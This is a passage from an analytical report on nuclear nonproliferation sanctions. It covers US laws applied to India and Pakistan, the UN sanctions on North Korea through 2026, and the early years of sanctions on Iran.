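| Glenn amendment (1977, rewritten 1994) | Exploding a nuclear device, among other acts | Under the 1994 version: aid, arms, government credit, bank loans and sensitive exports | No waiver for a test, only a delay of up to 30 days |
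| Pressler amendment (1985, Pakistan only) | A year in which the president did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device and that aid would reduce the risk of its getting one | Most economic and military aid | Certify again each year |

The Glenn amendment was by far the broadest. After a nuclear test, it also required the president to oppose loans to the country from the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and similar bodies. Humanitarian aid and food were exempt. Highsmith, who worked on nuclear law at the State Department for 28 years, recalls that some people saw these sanctions as a "death sentence" because they covered so much and the president could not waive them.

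Congress left out the waiver because it did not trust the White House. Leonard Weiss, a senior aide to Senator John Glenn, said members feared in 1981 that President Ronald Reagan would excuse a Pakistani test to keep fighting the Soviet Union in Afghanistan (quoted in Morrow and Carriere, *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan*, 1999).

A government under Glenn sanctions also had no way to earn relief. The law did not specify how the sanctions would end, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Sanctions* (2001) points out, and a country cannot undo a nuclear test. The law was a reasonable way to deter a first test but a poor way to bargain with a government that had already carried one out, because it offered no benefit for good behaviour afterwards.

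### Pakistan and American aid, 1972 to 1990

Pakistan sought nuclear weapons because it feared India. In the 1971 war, Indian troops helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh, and Pakistan lost more than half its population. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power that December, ordered work on a bomb within weeks. Carl Robichaud, writing in Asterisk, recalls Bhutto's remark that Pakistanis would "eat grass or leaves" if they had to. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 made Pakistan's effort more urgent. By the late 1970s Pakistan was secretly building a centrifuge plant from designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

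The United States first suspended aid to Pakistan in 1977 over its plan to buy a reprocessing plant from France. France backed out in 1978 and the aid resumed, but by then Pakistan had a second route to the bomb, its centrifuge project. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter found that the project violated the Symington amendment and cut off most aid again.

In December 1979, Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United States wanted to arm the Afghan resistance and had to send the supplies through Pakistan, so in 1981 Congress set aside the Symington restrictions. A six-year aid programme of $3.2 billion followed, and another worth $4 billion came in 1986. These sums come from the U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999).

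The Pressler amendment of 1985 gave Pakistan more room in practice, although it looked like a tightening. The Symington amendment penalised a state for acquiring enrichment technology, which Pakistan had already done. Under the Pressler amendment, aid could continue as long as the president certified that Pakistan did not possess a finished nuclear device. Pakistan could therefore keep receiving aid while doing nearly everything short of completing a bomb. According to Hathaway, few people in 1985 expected a president ever to withhold the certification.

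In October 1990, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device, which US law required for aid to continue. Soviet forces had left Afghanistan the year before, so the United States no longer needed Pakistan as much. Most aid stopped, along with the delivery of 28 F-16 fighter aircraft that Pakistan had bought.

| Year | American decision | Money | Pakistan's programme |
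|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Carter applies the Symington amendment | Most aid ends | Enrichment plant under construction |
| 1981 | Congress sets the restrictions aside | $3.2 billion over six years | Enrichment plant being completed |
| 1986 | New aid programme | $4 billion | Enriching uranium |
| 1990 | Bush does not certify under the Pressler amendment | Most aid and arms deliveries end | Bush can no longer certify that Pakistan has no device |
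| 1998 | Clinton applies the Glenn amendment | Little American aid left to cut; $1.2 billion in IMF loans held up | Six announced tests |
| 2001 | George W. Bush waives the remaining nuclear sanctions | A separate law on military coups still limits aid | Tested weapons |

American officials had hoped that generous aid, including modern aircraft, would make Pakistan feel safe enough to do without a bomb. Miller treats the failure of this aid as evidence that rewards work less well than sanctions. Andrew Coe gives a better explanation in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues. He argues that Pakistan expected the aid whether or not it stopped work on the bomb, so the aid gave it no reason to stop.

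The sanctions that began in 1990 lasted longer but remained narrow. They covered American aid and arms, not ordinary trade, and Congress exempted most economic aid from the Pressler amendment in 1995. International lenders kept dealing with Pakistan, and in October 1997 the IMF agreed to lend it $1.56 billion. Pakistan kept its weapons capability through these years but did not test a weapon.

### What the 1998 sanctions stopped

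India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, about two months after a Hindu nationalist government took office. Pakistan followed with six announced tests on 28 and 30 May. President Bill Clinton immediately imposed sanctions on both countries under the Glenn amendment. Nobody had used the amendment before, and the administration took until 18 June to publish the details.

American aid to India was tiny compared with the Indian budget. India was due to receive $54.3 million in development aid that year, but two-thirds of it went to purposes exempt from sanctions, such as child health. Hathaway counts a loss of about $12 million in direct aid and $9 million in housing loan guarantees, plus a few million left over from earlier years.

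The limits on trade finance mattered more. The US Export-Import Bank, which provides loans and guarantees to help foreigners buy American goods, had to stop support for about $500 million of pending exports to India. A longer ban might have affected another $3.5 billion. Morrow and Carriere list several large projects that stalled, including a 1,000-megawatt power plant in Bangalore. The Indian air force also had to postpone the first flight of a new combat aircraft because the plane relied on American engines and flight controls.

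Fourteen countries also suspended aid programmes, but only Japan's measures involved large sums. Japan cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans to India and suspended lending to Pakistan, which had totalled $231 million in 1997–98. The G-8 (the seven largest Western economies and Russia) agreed to postpone World Bank and IMF loans for anything beyond basic human needs. The United States needed this help because it held less than 18 percent of the votes in those institutions. The seven Western members together had only about 45 percent, so they needed votes from other shareholders, such as the Nordic countries.

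Cooperation did not extend to technology. No other country adopted export controls like the American ones on goods with both civilian and military uses, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000). French and Russian arms makers were reportedly eager to replace American suppliers.

### The damage to each economy

The ban on new official loans barely affected India. The World Bank pays out a typical project loan over four to eight years, so money from older loans kept arriving. In the fiscal year that ended in March 1999, India received $2.7 billion in official aid, only 5 percent less than the year before.

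Private investors reacted faster. India's net capital inflows from April to June 1998 fell $4.2 billion from the same months of 1997, a drop of about 1 percent of its economy. India made up most of the shortfall by selling more than $4 billion in bonds to Indians living abroad.

Morrow and Carriere tried to work out how much of the investors' retreat was due to sanctions. This was hard because Asia was in a financial crisis, investors feared a war, and the Indian government had just announced an unpopular budget. They compared daily share prices in Bombay with an index for the rest of Asia. Indian shares fell almost 10 percent against the index just after Washington published the details of the sanctions, and rose about 12 percent when the US Senate voted to weaken them. Those movements suggest that sanctions had some effect. But Indian shares did not recover after Clinton lifted most of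 the penalties, and Morrow and Carriere conclude that economic policy did more damage than sanctions.

By two estimates, the sanctions cost India little. The Indian government put the total cost for 1998 at about $1.5 billion, or 0.4 percent of national income. The Trade Commission's model put the effect of the American measures at $320 million.

Pakistan was in a far weaker position than India because it relied on the IMF to help pay for its imports. When it tested its nuclear weapons, it had not yet received $1.2 billion of its 1997 IMF loan. The United States and its partners blocked that money, and private lenders and investors became alarmed. A $1.5 billion rescue by Arab banks also stalled because the Islamic Development Bank, the arranger, wanted Pakistan to settle matters with Washington and the IMF first.

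| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency reserves, April 1998 | $26 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Reserves in autumn 1998 | Above the April level by October | $458 million in early November |
| IMF loans awaiting payment | None | $1.2 billion |
| Share prices | Fell 27% from May to the end of the year, against 4% in the rest of Asia | By mid-July, had fallen 34% more than the rest of Asia |
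| Economic growth | 5.6% in 1998 | 3.1% in the year to June 1999, against a forecast of 6% |

Pakistan caused some of its own trouble. On the day of its first tests, the government froze all foreign currency accounts to prevent a run on the banks. The freeze cut off the money that Pakistanis abroad had been sending home, one of the country's main sources of foreign currency.

The Trade Commission's estimate that the American sanctions would cost Pakistan only $57 million leaves out most of the harm, which came from the blocked IMF loan and the panic that followed. The estimate comes from a trade model and covers only the American measures. The Commission also reported that Pakistan's economy grew 5.4 percent in 1998. This is close to the 5.3 percent that Morrow and Carriere give for the fiscal year ending that June, so it probably covers a period when the sanctions had hardly affected the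 economy.

### How the sanctions came off

Congress began to undo the sanctions after two months to protect American wheat sales. Pakistan was the third-largest foreign buyer of American wheat and had an auction planned for mid-July. American farmers could not compete without government-backed credit, which the Glenn amendment prohibited. The Senate voted 98 to 0 to exempt farm credit for a year, and the farmers won the contract. That month the administration also said it would abstain on a new IMF loan to Pakistan rather than oppose it.

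In October 1998 Congress allowed the president to waive most of the economic penalties for one year. Clinton announced in November that he would, citing commitments both countries had made about further tests. A year later Congress gave the president power to waive all three laws for India and Pakistan indefinitely. Hathaway observes that American nonproliferation law was then more lenient toward Pakistan than at any time since 1990, although Pakistan had tested six bombs in the meantime.

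The Pakistani army overthrew the elected government on 12 October 1999, while Congress was finishing that bill. The coup triggered separate "democracy sanctions" on aid, which the Carnegie Endowment (2001) lists among the penalties still in force two years later. The nuclear sanctions ended first. President George W. Bush waived the remaining ones on both countries on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The United States was about to go to war in Afghanistan and needed Pakistan's help again.

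### Was the bomb worth any price?

One explanation for the failure of sanctions is that both governments wanted the bomb so badly that no likely penalty would have changed their minds. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* (1998) came close to this view, noting that both countries' determination left the United States with few options.

Pakistan's decision to test nuclear weapons in May 1998 is the best evidence that fear of an enemy's weapons can outweigh the threat of sanctions. India's tests had just shown Pakistan that its enemy had working weapons. Pakistan's leaders had also watched for two weeks as the United States applied the Glenn amendment to India, and they knew that President Clinton could not exempt them. Their economy depended on an IMF loan that the United States could help to block. Miller expects threats to work when they are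 credible and the sanctions would do serious harm. Both conditions held, but Pakistan tested anyway.

Pakistan judged a test to be worth the sanctions, but it expected them to do less damage than they did, so the case is less clear-cut than it looks. Its finance minister, Ishaq Dar, later said that "we never expected to have that serious impact". The government had already gone without most American aid since 1990, and it may have assumed that new sanctions would add little. It might also have expected Washington to relent, as it had in 1981.

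Outside pressure probably also made the tests more popular, which rewarded an elected government for going ahead. Lavoy, a Pentagon official who worked on nonproliferation, wrote that defying the threat of sanctions had "spurred the nationalist fervor" in both countries.

India is a poor test of the same explanation. Its government accepted a cost of about 0.4 percent of national income, which is little evidence of what it would have done at ten times that cost.

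### Did the United States give up too easily?

The other explanation is that the United States needed both countries for too many other purposes to keep up the pressure. The dates fit this well in Pakistan's case. Washington relaxed its sanctions in 1981, when it needed a route into Afghanistan, restored them in 1990, after the Soviet army had left, and removed them in 2001, when it needed Pakistan for another Afghan war. If the sanctions had depended on Pakistan's progress toward a bomb, they would have been heaviest in the early 1980s, when there was still time to prevent a weapon.

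The United States also had competing commercial and political interests in India. American companies wanted access to a large market that had begun to open in 1991. The number of Indian Americans had tripled since 1980 to 1.2 million, and by 1999 more than a quarter of the House of Representatives belonged to a caucus that promoted closer ties with India. Many members of Congress also saw India as a counterweight to China.

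Keeping up the sanctions would also have cost the United States a modest amount. The Trade Commission estimated the American loss at $161 million. But the losses fell on well-organised groups such as wheat farmers and engineering firms, and no comparable lobby pressed for the uncertain benefits of discouraging future bombs.

Pakistan's weakness also protected it. Senator Richard Lugar warned within days of the tests that sanctions could destabilise the country, and that an unstable Pakistan with nuclear weapons was not in America's interest. Officials also worried that a bankrupt government might sell its nuclear technology. India was too big for the sanctions to hurt much. The United States could have hurt Pakistan badly, but that risked a collapse, which Pakistan's nuclear weapons made more dangerous.

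Firmer sanctions would not necessarily have stopped Pakistan. It did not abandon enrichment despite the cut-offs of 1977 and 1979, and it did not dismantle anything despite the longer one after 1990. But all of these were fairly narrow. Nobody blocked IMF lending, the measure that later hurt most, before Pakistan had a bomb.

Each explanation seems right about a different period. Competing interests best explain why Pakistan could finish a bomb in the 1980s while facing such light penalties, and why the 1998 sanctions faded within months. But security better explains Pakistan's decision to test, which came before the United States weakened the 1998 sanctions. To stop Pakistan, even a sanctioning country with no competing interests would have had to offer it some protection against India or impose penalties that outweighed the value Pakistan placed on its survival.

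### What the sanctions achieved

Outside pressure probably delayed India's tests. Ramaswamy Venkataraman, India's defence minister in 1983 and later its president, said that India had finished preparing for a test that year but shelved it "because of international pressure", and that the same thing happened in 1995. That pressure included more than the threat of sanctions, and India could keep developing its weapons without testing them. Still, 24 years passed between India's first and second rounds of tests. Hathaway thinks both countries might have moved faster, and more dangerously, if the United States had not objected.

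The sanctions of 1998 achieved less. When the State Department announced them, it did not ask either country to disarm. It asked both to:

- stop testing;
- sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions;
- refrain from deploying or testing missiles and nuclear weapons;
- stop making bomb material, and join talks on a treaty to ban its production;
- restrict exports of sensitive technology;
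- reduce tensions with each other, including over Kashmir.

These were demands to cap the two nuclear programs, which should be easier to win than demands to reverse them. Only the first was clearly met. Both governments said in September 1998 that they were ready to sign the test ban, but neither did. Both tested missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. In 1999 India published a draft doctrine for nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air. That same year, Pakistani forces crossed into the Indian-held part of Kashmir, starting a short war.

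Even the halt in testing may owe little to sanctions. In May 1998, India announced that it would stop testing, before Washington had worked out what the penalties were. Sanctions have remained a threat since then, however, because under the 1999 law either country would lose its waivers if it tested again, and the Glenn sanctions would return. This is a better use of the sanctions than the original one, since each government can avoid them by continuing not to test.

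The sanctions had a mixed record as a warning to other countries. Morrow and Carriere thought that investors' reaction would worry any government that relied on foreign capital, and Highsmith says that both countries kept losing foreign investment well after the sanctions ended. But Morrow and Carriere warned in 1999 that longer waivers would undermine the threat to others. They argued that a threat deters best when the sender cannot choose to drop it. The Glenn amendment met that standard on the day of a test, because Clinton had to impose sanctions, but it could not prevent Congress from changing the law a few weeks later.

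India then won a larger concession. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear explosion, tells its members not to sell reactors or fuel to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless inspectors have access to all of that state's nuclear material. The group's rules class India as a non-nuclear-weapon state. In 2008 the United States persuaded the members, who decide unanimously, to make an exception for India after what Highsmith calls an "extensive and bruising lobbying campaign". India opened its civilian reactors to inspection but not its military plants. Ten years after its tests, it could buy foreign reactors and fuel without giving up any weapons. Pakistan received no such exemption.

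## How did North Korea build an arsenal under UN sanctions?

North Korea built a nuclear arsenal despite far heavier sanctions than India or Pakistan ever faced. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. In the years that followed, the UN Security Council banned nearly all of the country's main exports, limited its oil imports and told other governments to send its workers home. By January 2026, North Korea had probably assembled about 60 warheads, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook.

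Most of that pressure came late. The Security Council hardly restricted ordinary trade until 2016. By then North Korea had tested four nuclear devices, and first China and then Russia weakened the sanctions. North Korea's longest known halt in plutonium production resulted from a 1994 agreement, before the UN imposed any sanctions on it.

### The 1994 freeze

In early 1994 North Korea was running a small reactor at Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, and had a reprocessing plant nearby. American intelligence agencies thought it might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. That spring North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel without letting inspectors check it properly. The Clinton administration began to seek UN sanctions and drew up plans to bomb the site, and North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and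 revived talks between the two governments, which signed a deal called the Agreed Framework in October.

North Korea shut the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped building two much larger reactors, and let IAEA inspectors stay to monitor the freeze. In return, the United States promised to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and organise a consortium to build two power reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003. Both governments agreed to move towards normal diplomatic and trade relations.

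The plants stayed shut for eight years. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

*From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) blames the collapse on failures by both sides. Congress paid for the oil reluctantly, and deliveries often ran late. The United States kept most of its trade sanctions until 2000, and the consortium didn't pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea was secretly buying enrichment equipment, some of it from A. Q. Khan's network in Pakistan. American officials confronted North Korea about this in October 2002, and the consortium stopped the oil the next month. Within a few months, North Korea had expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and announced that it was leaving the NPT.

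The secret purchases suggest that North Korea's leaders wanted a route to the bomb whatever the United States did. They could also have been a fallback in case the United States, already years behind schedule, did not keep its side of the deal. Either way, letting the freeze collapse did harm because it freed North Korea to use the spent fuel at Yongbyon, which already held enough plutonium for several bombs. The enrichment effort was probably still years from producing one. North Korea used plutonium in its 2006 test.

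Sanctions mattered in 1994 mainly as a threat, and the United States was also threatening air strikes. The deal depended mostly on rewards.

### From luxury goods to oil

The *2020 Defence White Paper* (2020) of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense lists 11 Security Council resolutions against North Korea, each of which followed a nuclear or missile test. All 11 passed unanimously. (An ICBM is an intercontinental ballistic missile, the kind that could reach the United States.)

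| Test | Resolution | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launches, July 2006 | 1695, July 2006 | Demand that states stop missile-related transfers |
| First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 1718, October 2006 | Bans on heavy weapons, missile technology and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| Second nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | 1874, June 2009 | Wider arms ban; limits on finance; a panel of experts to monitor sanctions |
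| Long-range rocket, December 2012 | 2087, January 2013 | Tighter export controls; closer watch on banks |
| Third nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | 2094, March 2013 | More banned goods; stronger financial sanctions |
| Fourth nuclear test, 6 January 2016, and a long-range rocket | 2270, March 2016 | Limits on coal, iron and other mineral exports; compulsory cargo searches |
| Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 2321, November 2016 | Cap on coal exports; bans on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
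| Missile test, May 2017 | 2356, June 2017 | Wider scope for existing sanctions |
| Two ICBM tests, July 2017 | 2371, August 2017 | Full bans on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports |
| Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 2375, September 2017 | Ban on textile exports; first limits on oil; no new work permits |
| ICBM test, November 2017 | 2397, December 2017 | Much lower fuel cap; bans on most remaining exports; workers abroad sent home |

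For the first ten years, the Council targeted weapons parts, the banks that paid for them and the leadership's luxuries, so a country could obey every resolution and still buy North Korean coal. Even the coal limits of March 2016 exempted trade that supported people's "livelihoods", and NK News' *UNSC N.Korea sanctions in plain English* judged the exemption broad enough for trade to continue as usual. In 2006 the Council gave governments a month to report on how they were enforcing the sanctions, but ten years later almost half had not replied.

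In 2016 the UN Security Council began targeting North Korea's income. It reasoned in *Security Council resolution 2397 (2017)* that earnings from coal, seafood, textiles and workers abroad all helped to fund the weapons. By that logic, almost any export is a legitimate target. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023) calculated in *The Economic Costs of Trade Sanctions* that the share of North Korea's earlier trade covered by UN bans rose from zero to 20 percent after the March 2016 resolution, and to almost 60 percent by the end of 2017.

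The Security Council restricted oil last. The United States wanted a full embargo in September 2017, but the Council agreed only to limits, as BloombergQuint's *Sanctions to Cut North Korea Fuel Imports as Crude Keeps Flowing* (2017) reported. North Korea had been importing about 8.5 million barrels a year, including 4.5 million barrels of refined products such as petrol and diesel. The Council limited imports of refined products to 2 million barrels a year in September and 500,000 in December, but left crude oil at 4 million, roughly what the country was already getting. Even after the December cut, North Korea could legally import more than half its usual oil.

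The December resolution also gave other countries two years to send North Korean workers home. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations said in *UN Security Council Resolution 2397 on North Korea* (2017) that nearly 100,000 of them were abroad, mostly in China and Russia, and that the North Korean government took more than $500 million a year from their wages.

The Council usually chose its penalties after each test, so North Korea could not know beforehand what the next one would be. But in the last sanctions resolution, the Council committed itself to cutting oil exports to North Korea further if the country tested another nuclear device or ICBM. North Korea resumed ICBM tests in 2022, and that May the United States proposed the cuts. China and Russia vetoed them, so the Council failed to carry out an unusually specific threat the first time it had to.

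### What the sanctions cost

North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, according to South Korea's trade promotion agency. Imports fell much less. South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, estimated that the economy shrank 3.5 percent in 2017 and 4.1 percent in 2018.

North Korea publishes no reliable economic statistics, so Kim and colleagues estimated the damage from sanctions indirectly. They mapped each county's industries using firms mentioned in two state newspapers, and measured its brightness at night from satellite images. Counties that depended on banned exports lost more light than others between 2013 and 2019. The researchers used similar Chinese counties to convert light into output, then built a model of the whole economy from the results. They estimated that sanctions cut manufacturing output by 12.9 percent and real income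 by about 15 percent.

These are the best estimates available, but they depend on the model. When Kim and colleagues assumed that the state subsidised industry's imported materials, the estimated output loss fell to 9.6 percent. They also found that North Korea would have lost another 9.1 percent of output if it had not run a huge trade deficit after 2017. Nobody outside the country knows exactly how the government paid for the deficit.

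Still, a loss of this size is far larger than the 0.4 percent of national income that India endured in 1998. A democracy might well have changed its policy or its government.

### Who paid

The leadership shifted much of the burden of sanctions onto people with no say in the nuclear programme. A study by Kim and colleagues found that market prices of goods under import bans rose 38 percent on average, but found no such rise in Pyongyang, where the elite lives. The researchers suspect that the leadership moved supplies to the places it favoured.

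Satellite images show a similar pattern under the earlier, lighter sanctions. Lee's *International Isolation and Regional Inequality* (2018) found that when sanctions increased, the capital, manufacturing cities and trading towns near China grew brighter at night relative to the rest of the country. *Are economic sanctions against North Korea effective?* reports that cities suffered too after 2016, with night light growing more slowly across 25 of them. The slowdown was mildest in Pyongyang and near the Chinese border, and worse in coal-mining towns and inland cities with little industry.

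This was possible because the state controls foreign trade, decides who may live in the capital and punishes protest severely. Miners who lose their jobs cannot vote the government out. In Jentleson and Whytock's terms, the people who might have passed the pressure on to the leadership were either protected from it or powerless.

No outsider has seen the weapons budget, so it is harder to show directly that the leadership protected it. In the December 2017 resolution, the Council condemned a "massive diversion" of resources to weapons and cited UN figures that 41 percent of the population was undernourished. The programme also needs less foreign money than most, because North Korea mines its own uranium and sets its scientists' wages. Sanctions may have slowed the work by making some parts harder to get, but there is little sign of this in the testing record. North Korea conducted three of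 its six nuclear tests, and its first ICBM tests, in 2016 and 2017, as the sanctions tightened.

### China's choice

North Korea does more than 90 percent of its legal trade with China in most years, so sanctions hurt it about as much as China allows. China voted for all 11 resolutions, but usually negotiated weaker terms first. Most analysts think China's leaders dislike North Korea having nuclear weapons but are more afraid of it collapsing, which could send refugees into China and perhaps bring American troops to the border.

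Lee argued that in the earlier years China offset the restrictions other countries imposed. For a short time after 2016 it reinforced them instead. Chinese imports from North Korea fell by nearly 90 percent in 2018, which shows how much pressure China could apply when it wanted to. But it kept supplying crude oil, and at the vote on the December 2017 resolution its delegate insisted that the crisis needed a settlement that met "the security concerns of all parties", in the words of the United Nations' *Security Council Tightens Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). Enforcement weakened once summit diplomacy began. By June 2026 President Xi Jinping was in Pyongyang praising an "invincible friendship", as The European Conservative's *Expert Analysis Estimates Size of North Korean Nuclear Arsenal* (2026) reported.

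### Russia's veto

Russia had also voted for every sanctions resolution, but it later did more than tolerate breaches. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, it needed ammunition, and North Korea had plenty. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had tracked breaches of the sanctions since 2009. China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022, updated May 2024), South Korea, the United States and others saw the veto as a way to hide North Korean arms shipments to Russia. The sanctions remain in force. Eleven governments later set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN authority.

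North Korea has since sent Russia troops as well as munitions, and gets money, food and energy in return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *North Korea growth topped 3 pct for third straight year in 2025*. The Bank of Korea estimates that the economy grew 3.5 percent in 2025. The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) reported that this third straight year of growth above 3 percent took output past its 2017 level. Sanctions only partly explain the several bad years before the recovery, because the government also closed its borders in 2020 to keep out COVID-19.

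The Security Council meant the sanctions to make weapons a drain on the North Korean economy, but because of trade with Russia, arms factories now help to support it.

### Stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea can raise money through theft without a friendly government having to buy anything from it. In its last report, in March 2024, the UN panel counted 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion from a single exchange, Bybit, in an attack the FBI attributed to North Korea. The thieves cannot turn all of it into usable cash, but the amount stolen was slightly more than half of what North Korea earned from all its exports in 2016.

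The drafters of the early resolutions could not have planned for cryptocurrency, which did not exist in 2006. A state under a trade ban has years to look for income that the ban does not cover.

### Relief as a bargaining chip

North Korea has shown several times that it wants sanctions lifted, which is the best evidence that they had some bargaining value.

In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, North Korea agreed in principle to give up its nuclear programmes. That same month the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. North Korea stayed away from the talks and tested its first nuclear device the next year. In February 2007 it agreed to shut its nuclear facilities at Yongbyon in exchange for fuel oil, but it did so only in July, after the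 United States had arranged for the money to be returned. The case also alarmed other banks, so North Korea probably stood to lose much more than $25 million. The shutdown did not last. Talks broke down over how to verify North Korea's declarations, and international inspectors left in April 2009.

The next opening for diplomacy came after the sanctions of 2017. Kim Jong Un, who had ruled since 2011, announced a halt to nuclear and ICBM tests in April 2018 and met President Donald Trump in Singapore that June. Kim promised to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", which neither government defined, and Trump suspended large military exercises with South Korea. For a while the two sides did roughly what China had proposed at the Security Council, which was for North Korea to pause its tests in exchange for a pause in the exercises.

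In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the nuclear plants at Yongbyon in return for relief from the economic measures in five of the 11 UN resolutions (Croucher, 2026, *Why Trump Should Go Nuclear With North Korea's Little Rocket Man*). Trump replied that this amounted to lifting all the sanctions and that North Korea had nuclear sites elsewhere, and he left without a deal.

The five resolutions were those that hurt trade most. Kim Jong Un did not ask for relief from the old bans on arms and luxury goods, and he would hardly have offered Yongbyon if the newer measures had not hurt him. But he was offering only to cap his programme, and would have kept his warheads, missiles and at least one enrichment plant outside Yongbyon. The Security Council was demanding that he abandon everything, and North Korean officials had already cited Libya as a warning against doing so.

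Sanctions may also deserve less credit for the talks than the timing suggests. Kim and colleagues note that nuclear tests stopped just after the last round of sanctions, which could mean that the pressure worked. But Kim Jong Un had declared his nuclear force complete in November 2017, so he probably gave up little by stopping the tests. North Korea has also not resumed nuclear testing during years of growing trade with Russia, so fear of sanctions is unlikely to be the main reason for the pause.

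It is hard to say whether Trump should have taken the offer. Yongbyon was North Korea's only known source of plutonium, and closing it would have slowed the arsenal's growth. But the relief would have given up most of the economic pressure while leaving the hidden sites running. The obvious compromise was to trade part of the relief for part of the programme. Millar and colleagues blame the lack of a plan that tied particular incentives to particular steps. The resolutions had the same gap. The Council said only that it was prepared to "suspend or lift" measures in light of compliance, and did not specify what relief North Korea would get for any step short of full disarmament.

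### The arsenal in late 2026

SIPRI estimated that North Korea had 20 to 30 warheads at the time of the Hanoi summit. It now estimates 60, which Asia Economy's *President Lee* (2026) notes is ten more than a year earlier. SIPRI also thinks the country has material for at least 30 more. In August, South Korea's defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120, whereas Trump had cited 57, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). All of these figures are estimates from satellite images, state photographs and intelligence, because no inspector has been inside the country for 17 years.

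Production is still growing. In September the IAEA identified a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said in January that the North makes enough bomb material for up to 20 weapons a year.

On 26 November state media reported that Kim Jong Un had toured two plants that make nuclear material, days after he ignored Trump's offer to meet. He called the possession and growth of the arsenal "an irreversible reality", according to NPR's *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026). He has said he could return to talks if the United States drops its "hostile policy" and respects North Korea as a nuclear state. Experts told the Associated Press that he wants this recognition partly so he can demand an end to sanctions. *What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance* (Panda, 2026) reads the tour as a possible hint about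 the kind of arms control talks Kim would accept.

Croucher argues for something similar. North Korea would stop making bomb material and let inspectors back in, in exchange for limited relief that the United States could reverse. Ahn Ho-young, a former South Korean ambassador to Washington, objects that this would convince Kim Jong Un that his nuclear ambitions had paid off, and that he would spend the proceeds on his forces. Ahn's worry is reasonable, but the present policy is not preventing either result. A more practical difficulty is that relief would win fewer concessions now than in 2019, when sanctions had just taken about 15 percent of the country's income and Russia was not yet buying its shells.

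## What did sanctions on Iran achieve?

Sanctions helped to produce the 2015 agreement that capped Iran's nuclear programme. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and imposed broader sanctions, but these did not produce another cap. Iran has never tested a nuclear weapon, and its government denies wanting one. But by June 2025, Iran had enough nearly bomb-grade uranium for about ten weapons. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants that month, and in February 2026 they started a wider war.

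Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, and to about 90 percent for a bomb. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine-tenths of the work needed to reach bomb grade. This is why governments argue over enrichment levels and stockpiles long before anyone has built a weapon.

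The IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile of near-weapons-grade uranium*. Iran apparently halted the weapons work three years before the first UN sanctions and soon after American troops invaded neighbouring Iraq. The UN sanctions were therefore a response to enrichment, which Iran did not halt for long.

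### 2006 to 2012: sanctions and enrichment both grew

Between 2003 and 2005, Britain, France and Germany tried to talk Iran out of enriching uranium, and Iran suspended the work for most of that time. In March 2005 it offered to limit enrichment at first to a plant of 3,000 centrifuges under inspection. The Europeans wanted no enrichment at all, and Iran resumed it in early 2006. In July the Security Council ordered Iran to stop, and in December it imposed its first sanctions.

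The Council added to these sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010. It banned supplies for the nuclear and missile programmes, stopped Iran from exporting arms, barred other countries from selling it heavy weapons, and froze the assets of people and companies involved. It never banned Iranian oil exports. The United States had prohibited nearly all of its own trade with Iran since 1995, so it had little trade left to cut.

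High oil prices softened the blow. Iran earned close to $100 billion from oil exports in 2011, and its economy was still growing.

Iran had a few hundred centrifuges when the first UN sanctions began. By November 2012 it had installed more than 13,000 and made over seven tonnes of low-enriched uranium. It started enriching to almost 20 percent in 2010. It also built a second plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders revealed in 2009.

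The sanctions may still have slowed the work, because Iran had trouble buying the special steel and carbon fibre that better centrifuges need. But sabotage slowed it too. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, and assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Even in these years, nobody could fully separate the effects of sanctions from those of force.

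### 2012 to 2015: the oil and banking sanctions

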